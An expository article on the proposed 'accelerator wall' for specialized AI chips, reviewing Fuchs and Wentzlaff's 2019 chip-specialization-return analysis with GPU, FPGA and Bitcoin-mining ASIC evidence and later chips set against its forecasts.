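# The accelerator wall and the limits of hardware specialization for AI

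## What specialized chips are and why their gains might run out

The accelerator wall is a proposed limit on how much chips can improve through specialization, which means designing a chip for a narrow class of computations and leaving out whatever they do not need. Such a chip, or a specialized part of a larger chip, is called an accelerator. Accelerators do nearly all large-scale AI computing and have improved very fast. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) named the limit and argued that accelerators depend heavily on better transistors for their gains, so their progress would stall soon after progress in transistors does. Whether this holds for AI depends on how chips work.

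### Transistors and the power limit

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a digital chip is a circuit of billions of them on a piece of silicon. Nearly all digital chips use one transistor technology, CMOS, which manufacturers improve in generations, or process nodes, with names such as 28 nm, 7 nm and 3 nm. (The names once matched a length on the chip but no longer do.) A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, and each one takes less energy to switch. Pellauer (2024), in *Programmable Accelerators*, lists three Nvidia processors: 7.1 billion transistors at 28 nm in 2014, 21.1 billion at 12 nm in 2017, and 54.2 billion at 7 nm in 2020. Power limits how many of its transistors a chip can run at once. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)*, uses the formula power = frequency × CV², where C is the capacitance of the circuit (roughly, how much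 charge it takes to switch it) and V is the voltage. For decades voltage fell along with transistor size, so a square millimeter with more transistors on it drew about the same power as before. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended between 2007 and 2012, according to Hennessy and Patterson (2019) in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*. Since then, denser chips have also run hotter. A chip that reaches the limit of its cooling has to slow its clock or leave some of its transistors idle. Both area and power therefore limit a chip's transistor budget, the number of transistors it can hold and run.

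### From CPU to ASIC

Under a power limit, a chip can do more work only by spending less energy on each operation. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, spends a lot of energy on steps other than the calculation itself. It runs a program as a sequence of simple instructions. To add two numbers, it must fetch the instruction from memory, decode it, bring the numbers to the adder, add them, and store the result. Modern CPUs also guess which instructions come next, start on them, and discard the work if the guess is wrong. In return, the same CPU can run any program.

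A GPU, originally a graphics chip, spreads that overhead over more arithmetic. One instruction drives many arithmetic units in lockstep, each on its own data, which suits work that repeats one step over a large array. Newer GPUs also have instructions that each do more arithmetic. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) describes one in Nvidia's V100 that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the product to a third, performing 128 arithmetic operations for a single fetch and decode.

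An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a grid of small logic blocks whose connections the customer sets after manufacture. The computation becomes a circuit, so the chip can run it without instructions. Dally and colleagues estimate that the adjustable wiring reduces efficiency on a given task by a factor of 10 to 100. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has its circuit fixed during manufacture. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), ASICs offer the highest efficiency and the least flexibility, a tradeoff that is worthwhile for stable, high-volume work.

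The four names mark degrees of specialization only roughly. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is an ASIC in that its circuits serve only neural networks, but it still runs programs and can handle many different networks, whereas a Bitcoin-mining ASIC can compute only one function. Hennessy and Patterson therefore reserve "ASIC" for single-function chips and class TPUs and GPUs together as programmable chips for a particular domain. A hardwired chip, which has the weights of one AI model built into its circuits, is more specialized than any of these.

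### The arithmetic of AI

AI suits specialized chips because so much of its computation is one operation, matrix multiplication. A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by a table of learned numbers (the weights), and sums the products. Matrix multiplication does this for many lists at once. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes MNK multiplications and about as many additions, which *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) counts as 2MNK operations. A single list of 4,096 numbers and a square table of weights require about 33.5 million operations. None of the 4,096 outputs depends on another, so a chip can compute them all at the same time.

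In inference, which means running a trained model, these multiplications typically account for most of the operations and most of the time, as *FlashQuant* (2026) notes. But that time may be spent reading memory rather than doing arithmetic. When a language model generates text for one user, one piece at a time, the chip reads each weight from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. If a weight takes two bytes, that is one operation per byte of weights. Serving 256 users together raises this to 256 operations per byte. When the ratio is low, memory speed limits how fast the model runs, and faster multipliers don't help.

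AI chips work mostly with floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Where a chemist writes 6.02 × 10²³, a chip stores a sign, an exponent (the 23) and a mantissa (the 6.02), with powers of two in place of powers of ten. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps between neighboring values. The standard 32-bit format has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, keeps all 8 exponent bits but only 7 mantissa bits. The closest value to π in BF16 is 3.140625. In the usual 4-bit format, FP4, which has only 16 bit patterns, it is 3. Replacing a number with the nearest one that a shorter format can express is called quantization. It cuts memory traffic in proportion to the bits, and it can shrink the multiplier by more than that, because each digit of one number must be multiplied by each digit of the other.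 By hand, multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen small products, while multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four.

### Speed, energy and cost

One chip can be better than another in speed, energy per operation or cost per operation, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in the others. Speed is the number of operations per second. Data sheets give peak throughput, the most a chip could do with every arithmetic unit busy, and real workloads achieve less. Doubling the number of multipliers doubles the speed and the power but leaves the energy per operation unchanged. Dally and colleagues attribute speed mostly to parallelism and efficiency to specialization.

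Once a chip reaches the power limit set by cooling, it can perform more operations per second only by using less energy on each one. A chip with a 1,000-watt limit that uses one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation cannot exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second, however many transistors it has.

The cost per operation includes the price of the chip, the electricity, and a share of the non-recurring engineering cost (NRE), the one-time expense of designing the chip and preparing its manufacture. A GPU used only to multiply matrices still has circuits for other tasks, which make the chip larger and more expensive. Memory and packaging are also a large part of the cost, according to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), and a better multiplier does not make them cheaper. In *Arch2030* (2016), Ceze, Hill and Wenisch considered specialized hardware prohibitively expensive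 for all but the few designs with a very large market. Two chips that use the same energy per operation can therefore differ enormously in cost per operation if one sells in the millions and the other in the thousands.

### The argument for a wall

The argument has four premises.

1. A chip's gain over an older chip is the product of a transistor gain and a design gain.
2. A fixed computation can be mapped to hardware in only finitely many good ways.
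3. Designers can take each of the large design steps (dropping instruction overhead, shortening numbers, skipping zeros) only once.
4. Transistor gains are slowing.

It follows that design gains cannot stand in for transistor gains for long.

Premise 1 is bookkeeping. Fuchs and Wentzlaff define the chip specialization return (CSR) as a chip's total gain divided by the gain expected from its transistors alone. For two chips A and B this gives

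$$\frac{\text{Gain}_A}{\text{Gain}_B}=\frac{\text{CSR}_A}{\text{CSR}_B}\times\frac{\text{Physical gain}_A}{\text{Physical gain}_B}$$

A chip's performance gain is the product of the gain from its transistors and its chip specialization return (CSR), which is the gain from its design. If chip A is twice as fast as chip B but has four times as many transistors of the same quality, A's CSR is half of B's, and A is the worse design. This relationship holds by definition, but the sizes of the two factors in real chips have to be estimated from the dates, manufacturing nodes, areas and speeds of chips on the market. The split between the factors is also partly a convention, because some design choices, such as adding more on-chip memory, are possible only with more transistors.

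One output of a matrix multiplication, a sum of 4,096 products, illustrates premise 2. A chip can compute the products one at a time with a single multiplier or all at once with 4,096, but any additional multipliers would be unused. Two-input adders then need a minimum of 12 rounds to sum the products. A chip could instead store every possible answer in a table, but the table for a single multiplication has 256 entries for 4-bit numbers and 4.3 billion for 16-bit numbers. Fuchs and Wentzlaff derive bounds of this kind for any computation whose steps and dependencies are known.

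In a plain-language version of the argument on the blog Computer Architecture Today, the same two researchers grant that the space of designs may be large, even though it is finite. The premise therefore supports their argument only if designers find most of the good mappings early. That can't be settled mathematically, so it has to be checked against case histories. The most telling ones come from computations that hardly change, such as Bitcoin mining and video decoding.

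Premise 3 on the blog is "Optimization gains are non-recurring." If instruction overhead takes a fraction f of a chip's energy, removing all of it improves efficiency by a factor of 1/(1 − f). If f is 90%, that is a factor of ten, and no overhead is left to remove. Numbers can be shortened in several steps, from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4, but after that only two more halvings are possible before a number is a single bit. Skipping zeros in a fixed pattern of two in every four weights at most halves the multiplications. Several kinds of evidence help estimate how many of these gains remain. Energy measurements show how much overhead is left. Analyses of number formats, training experiments and scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's quality to its size, its training data and, in some versions, its number format) show how short the numbers can get before the model gets worse. Hardwired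 chips give an idea of the limit of these gains.

On premise 4, Hennessy and Patterson found that by 2018 transistor density had fallen about 15-fold behind Moore's law, the 1975 forecast of a doubling every two years. Density kept rising while voltage stalled, which gave accelerators plenty of transistors to use. In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) write that transistors are now also shrinking more slowly, and they expect area to become a major limit on performance. It is safer to say that scaling is slowing than that it is ending, because in 2016 Ceze and colleagues reported a growing consensus that classical scaling had six to nine years left, and ten years later Yu and Wentzlaff still model eight further nodes. The relevant evidence is how much each new node improves density, energy and cost per transistor.

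Even if all four premises are true, how long "for long" is depends on the headroom, the improvement still available from each lever before it is exhausted. Suppose better transistors used to double performance every two years and then stopped improving. To keep up the old rate, design alone would have to improve performance 32-fold in the next decade and 1,024-fold over two decades. A hundredfold design gain would last about 13 years at that pace, and a tenfold gain not quite seven. Cost matters as much as physics in estimating headroom, because a gain is worth little if nobody can afford to build the chip.

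### The rival view

The main objection is to the word "fixed" in premise 2. AI workloads keep changing, and each change can make new design gains possible. In the abstract of a conference talk, Patterson expected machine-learning chips, developed jointly with the algorithms, to improve even faster than Moore's original 1965 prediction of a doubling every year. *Defying Moore* makes the more moderate claim that architectural innovation can contribute substantially to keeping AI chips improving at the pace of Moore's law.

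A neural network can reach its answer through different calculations. If training can produce a network that works with 4-bit weights, or with half its weights at zero, chip designers have an easier computation to work with, and they can map it onto hardware in ways nobody has tried. Fuchs and Wentzlaff count such changes of algorithm as design gains. They accept that neural networks, as a young field, were still yielding these gains in 2019, but they expected the gains to level off as the field matured. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how broadly to define the task. Multiplying two matrices of 16-bit numbers is a fixed computation with firm limits, but nobody knows the least computation needed to write a good answer to a question.

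Change is also a hazard for specialized chips, because a new algorithm can make one obsolete. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, builds a small model of the trade. Let S be the share of the work where more computing keeps improving the result, x the share of the hardware that goes to specialized logic, and R the efficiency advantage of that logic on the remaining work. The running time is

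$$T(x)=\frac{1-S}{1+(R-1)x}+\frac{S}{1-x}$$

and specialized logic shortens it only if R is greater than 1/(1 − S). At S = 0.9 the logic has to be more than ten times as efficient as programmable hardware, and at S = 0.95 more than twenty times.

The result assumes that specialized logic does not speed up the share S, but matrix units do. Lu counts them as programmable hardware, arguing that what counts as programmable changes with the dominant workload. Under that definition, the model is a warning about narrow circuits and gives little reason to doubt GPUs or TPUs. Lu expects many future gains to come from software and better models running on broadly useful chips. AI computing would then keep improving, but not through the many new chip designs that Patterson envisioned. The history of AI chips since 2012 can distinguish between these possibilities, provided one can tell how much of each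 gain came from transistors, chip design, and changes in what the chips had to compute.

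## The 2019 study that separated design gains from transistor gains

To tell design gains from transistor gains, Fuchs and Wentzlaff calculate each chip's specialization return (CSR), which they write in full as

$$\text{CSR}(\text{Alg},\text{Fwk},\text{Plt},\text{Eng})=\frac{\text{Gain}(\text{Alg},\text{Fwk},\text{Plt},\text{Eng},\text{Phy})}{\text{Gain}(\text{Phy})}$$

Gain is a chip's speed or energy efficiency on a fixed task. Alg stands for the algorithm, Fwk for the programming tools, Plt for the kind of chip (GPU, FPGA or ASIC), Eng for circuit engineering, and Phy for physical properties such as the number and speed of the transistors. CSR combines Alg, Fwk, Plt and Eng.

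The two researchers explain on Computer Architecture Today that they worked backwards because design involves too many factors to measure directly, while the transistors' contribution depends on a few figures in a datasheet. CSR is therefore a residual, so anything that speeds up a chip but is missing from the transistor estimate counts as design. If that estimate is a third too high, CSR comes out a quarter too low.

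### What the transistors alone should deliver

The physical model's inputs are a chip's process node, area or transistor count, clock frequency, and thermal design power (TDP), the heat its cooling has to handle. Published scaling equations give the speed and energy of a transistor at each node down to 7 nm, and an industry roadmap supplies the values for 5 nm. Because the tasks are highly parallel, the model measures speed by throughput, and twice as many active transistors at the same clock should do twice the work.

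Makers of specialized chips don't always disclose transistor counts. To fill the gap, Fuchs and Wentzlaff collected datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and fitted a curve,

$$TC = 4.99\times10^{9}\times D^{0.877},\qquad D=\frac{A}{N^2}$$

where A is the die area in square millimeters and N the node size in nanometers. Doubling D yields only 1.84 times as many transistors, which they put down to the difficulty of filling a large, complex chip. An 800 mm² chip at 5 nm has D = 800/25 = 32, so the formula gives about 104 billion transistors.

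The power limit prevents the chip from running all of its transistors. In a second set of curves, the number of active transistors (in billions) times frequency (in gigahertz) equals 2.15 × TDP^0.402 for nodes from 10 to 5 nm, with TDP in watts. At 800 watts and 1 GHz, that allows about 32 billion active transistors, 30% of the total. The limit reduces the chip's throughput from about 1,000 times to about 300 times that of the model's reference chip, a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm.

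On nodes from 55 to 40 nm, the number of transistors that can run grows as power raised to the 0.869, so doubling the power lets 83% more of them run, compared with only 32% more on the newest nodes. Idle transistors also leak current, and under a tight power budget this leakage can make an older node the better choice for a large chip.

Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, came out after the study, so it is a useful test of the study's formulas. *Defying Moore* lists its area as 840 mm², for which the first formula predicts 60 billion transistors. Pellauer gives the actual number as 54.2 billion, which is fairly close. The power curve is much less accurate. At the A100's 250 watts and 1.4 GHz, it allows 14 billion active transistors, about a quarter of the chip's total. Some gap is expected because many transistors are idle at any moment, especially in memory. But Fuchs and Wentzlaff appear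 to have fitted the curve to whole-chip transistor counts, and the A100's count is almost four times what the curve allows. The curve was partly a projection for the newest nodes, since no 5 nm chip was on sale in 2019.

On an older chip the area formula errs in the other direction. For 830 mm² at 28 nm, about the largest die that the manufacturing equipment can print, it gives 5.2 billion transistors, while the 28 nm processor on Pellauer's list has 7.1 billion. Between that chip and the A100 the true count grew 7.6-fold, and the formula would make it at least 11-fold. Used on such a pair, it would make the design gain look a third smaller than it was. (This only matters where the true count is unknown. The model accepts a published count instead.)

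The formula also assumes that all parts of a chip shrink at the same rate. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, cites an estimate based on three generations of Google's AI chips that the step from 7 to 5 nm increased the density of on-chip memory by only about 13%. The formula predicts 80% more transistors for the same step. It would therefore overstate the physical gain for a chip that is mostly memory, making the chip's CSR too low.

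The model leaves out off-chip memory bandwidth, which is probably its most serious omission for AI. Pellauer imagines a chip that only multiplies two long lists of numbers, element by element. With the A100's memory, 384 multipliers would use up all the bandwidth, and the A100 has about 12,000. Adding transistors to such a chip raises its physical potential but not its speed, so CSR falls even though the design is no worse. Faster memory raises CSR. According to *Exstill*, the gain from placing stacks of memory close to the processor came from packaging, but the CSR formula would count it as a gain from chip design.

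### Graphics: a mature field

The GPU evidence comes from game benchmarks, where the choice of games is a bigger concern than bandwidth. Fuchs and Wentzlaff took frame rates for 24 games, each tested by reviewers on more than 20 GPUs, and fitted curves to the results by release date. They show five cases in detail, covering 2011 to 2017. The transistor column below is the frame-rate gain divided by CSR.

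| Game and setting | Frame-rate gain | Due to transistors | CSR, speed | Gain in frames per joule | CSR, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crysis 3, Full HD | 4.15× | 4.4× | 0.95 | 4.71× | 1.27 |
| Battlefield 4, Full HD | 4.59× | 4.0× | 1.16 | 5.24× | 0.99 |
| Battlefield 4, Quad HD | 5.05× | 4.4× | 1.14 | 5.63× | 1.22 |
| GTA V, Full HD | 5.07× | 4.0× | 1.27 | 6.03× | 1.20 |
| GTA V, Full HD, 99th percentile | 5.91× | 4.1× | 1.44 | 7.50× | 1.47 |

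Design contributed somewhere between a small loss and a 47% gain over six years, while transistors contributed a factor of about four in speed.

To look further back, they compared GPU generations. Old and new GPUs have few games in common, so they averaged the gains over shared games only for pairs of generations with at least five. They linked the remaining pairs through generations in between. From Nvidia's Tesla generation at 65 nm to its Pascal generation at 16 nm, frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold. Average CSR stayed between 1.0 and 1.6, and Pascal's was roughly the same as Tesla's.

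CSR did change within that period. The first design on a new node always had a lower CSR than its predecessors, and later designs on the same node recovered the loss. CSR only measures one chip relative to another, so the choice of baseline matters. Those later designs look good when compared with the first, immature design on their node, but poor when compared with the last, polished design on the previous node.

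Fuchs and Wentzlaff point out that even a flat CSR is hard to maintain, because each generation needs new architectures and programming tools to get the same relative benefit from a more complex chip. Over the decade, GPU designers kept pace with transistor improvements but did not get ahead of them.

### Neural networks on FPGAs: a young field

The study's AI evidence comes from published designs for two image-recognition networks, AlexNet from 2012 and VGG-16 from 2014, all running on FPGAs made at 28 or 20 nm. Between the slowest and fastest AlexNet designs, speed improved about 24-fold and energy efficiency about 14-fold. For VGG-16, the gains were about 9-fold and 7-fold. VGG-16 needs about 20 times more operations per image than AlexNet and three times as much data, which strains an FPGA and leaves less room for tuning.

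CSR rose by up to six times in both networks, far more than in graphics. Part of the gain came from better algorithms. One group used the Winograd transform, which rearranges the arithmetic so that small image filters need fewer multiplications. Among the fastest designs, however, CSR stopped improving while speed continued to rise.

That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute the continued rise to a better physical budget, meaning that these designs used more of the FPGA. But an engineer who fills 90% of an FPGA where others filled 40% hasn't added any transistors to the chip, and most people would call that a design gain. If Fuchs and Wentzlaff had counted it that way, the best designs would have shown some further gain from specialization, and the flattening would be less clear. The data also span only four years, and they consider this field harder to predict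 than graphics. They forecast that its CSR would level off by analogy with older fields in the study, such as Bitcoin mining and video decoding, where CSR had already flattened.

### Three ways to specialize, and their limits

Chip records show how much CSR changed but not why. To explain the changes, Fuchs and Wentzlaff sort specialization techniques into three kinds, each of which a designer can apply to a chip's memory, communication or computation. They use Google's first TPU as an example.

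- **Simplification** removes or shrinks parts that the task does not need. The TPU multiplies 8-bit integers, so its multipliers are small.
- **Partitioning** copies a unit many times and divides the data among the copies. The TPU has a large grid of multipliers that all work at once.
- **Heterogeneity** gives different steps different circuits, or fuses several steps into one circuit. The TPU has a separate unit for the simple nonlinear function that follows each matrix multiplication.

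To find the limit of each kind, they represent a task as a dataflow graph. Every input, operation and output is a dot, and an arrow runs from each result to the step that needs it. In the table below, V is the number of dots, E the number of arrows, L the length of the longest chain of steps, W the largest number of values in any one stage, I the number of input bits and O the number of outputs. Each entry shows how time or space grows when a designer takes one technique to its limit.

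| | Simplification | Partitioning | Heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: time | V log W | L log W | L |
| Memory: space | W | W | E |
| Communication: time | E | L | L |
| Communication: space | V | W | E |
| Computation: time | E | L | I |
| Computation: space | 1 | W | 2^I × O |

For the sum of 4,096 products, the simplest circuit processes about 16,400 arrows in the dataflow graph one after another, and full partitioning cuts the time to the 13 steps of the longest chain. The extreme form of heterogeneity is a table that stores every possible answer. With 8,192 inputs of 16 bits each, the table would need 2^131,072 entries, so in practice designers fuse a few steps at a time.

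These bounds show that the gains from each technique are limited for a given graph. But they omit constant factors and assume unlimited area, so they can't show whether a real chip is within a factor of two of its limit or a factor of a hundred. They also change when the graph changes, for example when the Winograd transform removes multiplications.

### The sweep over 16 applications

Fuchs and Wentzlaff next used Aladdin, a simulator that estimates an accelerator's speed and power before anyone designs its circuits. They ran 16 programs through it, including encryption, sorting, matrix multiplication and a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network. For each program they tried 20 degrees of partitioning (from 1 to 524,288), 13 degrees of simplification and seven nodes from 45 to 5 nm, for up to 1,820 combinations. They measured all gains against a 45 nm design with no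 partitioning or simplification.

The study's detailed example is a 3D stencil, a filter that computes each point of a three-dimensional grid from its neighbors. More partitioning made it faster until every point that could be computed in parallel had its own unit. On old nodes, any further units were wasted. On newer nodes, the speed still improved because faster circuits let the designer fuse more steps into a single clock cycle. This improvement is among the gains that come from the transistors and the design jointly. The most energy-efficient design used 5 nm transistors, partitioned the work as far as it still helped, and simplified the chip as far as possible without slowing it down.

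Across all 16 programs, partitioning was the main source of speed gains, and better transistors were the main source of energy efficiency gains. Because additional units require additional transistors, Fuchs and Wentzlaff also count partitioning as a physical gain, so they attribute little of the improvement to CSR.

This accounting is reasonable for forecasting, because once transistor budgets stop growing, designers can't add units, and the gains that CSR excludes stop too. As a history of who contributed what, it undervalues designers' work. Keeping ten thousand units supplied with data takes a great deal of work, yet a design that manages it gets a CSR of only 1, and one that doesn't gets less. The sweep also holds the programs constant, so it can't capture the algorithm changes that raised CSR on the FPGAs.

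### Projecting the wall

In a 2017 talk Fuchs had already called the idea a "specialization wall". The 2019 study attaches numbers to it. For each field, Fuchs and Wentzlaff took the best chips at each level of physical capability and fitted two curves,

$$\text{Gain}=\alpha P+\beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Gain}=\alpha\log P+\beta$$

where P is the physical capability according to their model. On the linear curve each additional unit of capability is worth as much as the one before. On the logarithmic curve each doubling adds the same fixed amount, so returns diminish quickly. They then computed P for a chip at 5 nm, which the roadmap of the time named as the last node, and read off the gain.

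| | Speed gain to date | Further speed gain | Further energy-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics on GPUs | 16× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Neural networks on FPGAs | 22.5× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |

The linear curve generally fitted speed better and the logarithmic curve fitted energy better, so the upper figures for speed and the lower figures for energy are more credible. All the figures estimate the total remaining gain, including the benefit of moving to 5 nm, so the gain left for design alone is smaller.

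The graphics figure is low mainly because of the power curve. The projection assumes a GPU of up to 815 mm² at 1,500 MHz and 345 watts. By the formulas above, such a chip would hold 106 billion transistors but could run only 15 billion of them at that power. The A100 suggests that this estimate is too pessimistic, and a more generous power curve would push the projected wall further out.

Graphics cards with 5 nm chips have since come out, including the GeForce RTX 4090 in 2022, which uses a chip from TSMC's 5 nm class, according to Notebookcheck. In Videocard Benchmarks' *GeForce GTX 1070 vs GeForce RTX 4090*, which averages results from thousands of users, the RTX 4090 delivers 2.0 to 3.3 times the frame rate of the 2016 GTX 1070, depending on the test. The GTX 1070 was not the fastest card of its generation, so the gain over the best cards of the time was smaller, and the projection of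 1.4 to 2.5 times looks about right. This check is rough because older test programs may leave a fast card partly idle, and because the RTX 4090 runs at 2,230 MHz and 450 watts, both well above what the projection allowed. Its rated power is also three times that of the GTX 1070, so frames per rated watt hardly improved in these tests.

### After 5 nm

The roadmap was wrong about which node would be the last. In the scaling estimates that *Defying Moore* uses, a 3 nm transistor takes up 36% less area than a 5 nm one and switches about 12% faster, but it draws the same power and costs nearly as much. A projection to 3 nm would therefore be higher than the published one, but by less than the extra density suggests, because power was already a tighter limit than area.

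Wentzlaff has since revised the 2019 analysis with Yu. They model the nodes from 3 nm to A1.8 and find that matching past performance gains would take chips with at least 78 times the area and 117 times the manufacturing cost. They also find that power density levels off when designers stack a limited number of layers, so liquid cooling could keep the whole chip running. Both models predict a slowdown, but the main constraint in 2019 was the power to run the transistors, which better cooling would ease. In the newer model, the constraint is increasingly chip area and manufacturing cost, so cheaper area would help.

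*Defying Moore*'s sharpest complaint about the 2019 study is that it "lacks concrete treatment for deep learning". This is mostly fair. Two image networks on FPGAs are weak evidence about GPUs and TPUs that run language models, and the study has no data on those. Its modeling tool and data are public, so others could extend it. The closest later work, a survey called *Hardware Acceleration of LLMs* (2024), uses only half of the method. It applies the same scaling equations to convert the results of FPGA and ASIC accelerators for language models to a common 16 nm node, leaving out designs that compute inside the memory because their performance does not depend on the node alone. The conversion makes the designs comparable but does not track how CSR changed over time.

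*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues, contrary to Fuchs and Wentzlaff, that better architecture now yields larger gains than better manufacturing. It relies on the estimates in *Defying Moore*, so it is not independent evidence. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied years in which each node brought large gains and design contributed little by comparison. If a new node now brings little, design will supply a larger share of progress even if it improves no faster than before. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would regard that shift as a sign that the accelerator wall is approaching.

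The most serious objection to the study comes from *Accelerator Wall*, a 2019 lecture by Sinclair, a computer architect at the University of Wisconsin. Sinclair accepts that almost all of the gains came from transistors, but adds that "Applications and software are not static". The CSR formula can account for such changes because the algorithm is one of its terms, but the projections can't because they extend curves fitted to algorithms from 2018 and earlier. The projections are therefore most trustworthy for tasks whose algorithm cannot change.

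## Bitcoin miners and video codec chips

Bitcoin mining's algorithm is as close to unchangeable as any large industry's. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger, and the winner is the first to find a number, called a nonce, that gives the block a small enough hash. The function that computes the hash, SHA-256, turns any input into 256 bits that look random, so miners try one nonce after another. Replacing SHA-256 would take agreement across the network and make every existing mining chip worthless, so the chips' owners have a strong reason to resist it.

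No try depends on any other, so a million circuits can test a million nonces at once. Each try is also short. A block's header is 80 bytes long and SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte chunks, so the header takes up two chunks. The first chunk stays the same while the nonce changes, so its result can be reused. Each try then needs one pass for the second chunk and another because Bitcoin hashes the result a second time. A pass consists of 64 rounds of additions, bit rotations and simple logic. A designer can lay out all 128 rounds in a row, like an assembly line, and get one finished hash per clock cycle with hardly any memory.

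### From CPUs to mining ASICs

Miners started on CPUs, moved to GPUs and then FPGAs, and soon abandoned all three for ASICs. According to Fuchs and Wentzlaff, cheap hardware was good enough at first, but as mining got harder, electricity became the main cost and expensive custom chips began to pay for themselves. By late 2018 miners were using electricity at a rate of about 73 terawatt-hours a year, more than Austria uses. In *ASIC Clouds* (2016), Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues were surprised that companies were already running large data centers of single-purpose chips, given how much an ASIC costs to design.

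The best mining ASIC in the 2019 study calculates about 600,000 times as many hashes per second, per square millimeter of chip, as the baseline CPU, an AMD Athlon 64. It beats the worst ASIC by a factor of about 600, and the worst ASIC beats the CPU by a factor of about 1,000. Among the ASICs, better transistors account for a factor of about 300 and better design for a factor of about 2. In a narrower series from the end of 2012 to mid-2016, transistors account for a factor of 307 and design for 1.7, and the chip specialization return (CSR) did not improve in the last two years of the series.

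The designers did worse on energy, where CSR fell overall. It rose among the early chips at 130 and 110 nm and again among the later ones at 28 and 16 nm, but dropped sharply in between, when the industry went from 110 to 28 nm in 15 months.

That jump makes the factor of 300 larger than the improvement in transistors over those four years. Mining companies began on cheap, outdated nodes and caught up with ones that already existed, which they could do only once. Since then they have had to wait for new nodes like everyone else, though they adopt them early. James (2023), in *TSMC Goes Big, Samsung Small at 3 nm*, found Samsung's first chip with a new 3 nm transistor design inside a mining machine from MicroBT. The chip had no SRAM, the usual on-chip memory, which made it a cautious choice for a first product.

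### ASICBoost

The best-known improvement to the mining algorithm itself is ASICBoost, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit with a one-time gain of 20%. SHA-256 expands each chunk into 64 words, then mixes the words in one at a time. The second chunk of a Bitcoin header contains the nonce and only a few other fields, so a miner using ASICBoost can prepare several headers that differ in the first chunk but share the second, expand the second chunk once, and use the result for all of them.

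The gain is small because the mixing still has to be done separately for each header. Four headers sharing one expansion save three-quarters of the expansion work and eight save seven-eighths, so sharing it among more headers saves little more. Apart from this trick, according to Fuchs and Wentzlaff, most miners run the same calculation in parallel as many times as they can.

### The forecast against the miners of 2025 and 2026

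For chips at 5 nm, the study put the energy limit between 24.4 billion hashes per joule, on its logarithmic curve, and 82.1 billion, on its linear one. This was 1.4 to 5 times the best efficiency to date, which must therefore have been about 17 billion. Makers of mining machines quote the inverse, joules per terahash (J/TH), where a terahash is a trillion hashes. The conversion is

$$\text{billion hashes per joule}=\frac{1000}{\text{J/TH}}$$

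and the forecast range becomes 41 to 12.2 J/TH, with lower figures being better.

| Product | Measured on | Node | J/TH | Billion hashes per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdeer SEAL01 | chip | 4 nm | 18.1 | 55 |
| Bitdeer SEAL02 | chip | undisclosed | 13.5 | 74 |
| Bitdeer SEAL03 | chip | undisclosed | 9.7 | 103 |
| Bitdeer SEAL04-1 | chip | undisclosed | 6–7 | 143–167 |
| Bitmain S21XP Hydro | machine | undisclosed | 12 | 83 |
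| Bitmain S23 Hyd | machine | undisclosed | 9.5 | 105 |
| Bitdeer A4 Ultra Hydro | machine | undisclosed | 9.45 | 106 |

SEAL01 is the fairest test of the forecast because its node is public. The chip belongs to the generation the forecast covered, since 4 nm is a refinement of 5 nm. DigitalMoneyBox's *Bitdeer Announces New 4nm Bitcoin Mining Chip SEAL01* gives its efficiency as 18.1 J/TH, or 55 billion hashes per joule, which is well inside the forecast range. The logarithmic curve is generally the better fit for energy, but it was too low for mining, since SEAL01 is 2.3 times as efficient as the curve predicted.

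Newer products have passed the upper limit too. Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines* lists Bitmain's S21XP Hydro as the most efficient machine on the market in March 2025, when it was almost exactly at the limit. Bitmain rates its water-cooled S23 Hyd at 9.5 J/TH, and Bitdeer (2026) rates the A4 Ultra Hydro at 9.45 J/TH, give or take 5%. The A4's rating is about 29% better than the most optimistic forecast. The US company Auradine, which uses 3 nm chips, is aiming for 9.8 J/TH with its next models, according to Spark's *Bitcoin Mining Hardware Comparison* (2026). Air-cooled machines tend to be less efficient, and ViaBTC's *Best Bitcoin Miners in 2026* (2026) lists MicroBT's M70S at 13.5 J/TH.

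Chips tested on their own look even more efficient. Bitdeer (2025) reported 6 to 7 J/TH for early samples of SEAL04 in a low-voltage mode, which is 1.7 to 2 times the upper limit. A complete machine also loses energy in its power supply and may run its chips at a faster, less efficient setting. SEAL02 used 13.5 J/TH in Bitdeer's (2024) low-voltage tests, while TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Debuts SEALMINER A2 Bitcoin Miner with 16.5 J/TH Efficiency* (2024) reports 16.5 J/TH for the A2 machine.

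Newer nodes probably explain only part of the excess. *Defying Moore* estimates that a 3 nm transistor uses about 11% less energy per switch than a 5 nm one. If SEAL04 is a 3 nm chip (Bitdeer mentions only "advanced process nodes"), the upper limit would rise from 82 to 92 billion hashes per joule. The A4 machine would then be 15% above the limit, and the bare chip 55 to 81% above it.

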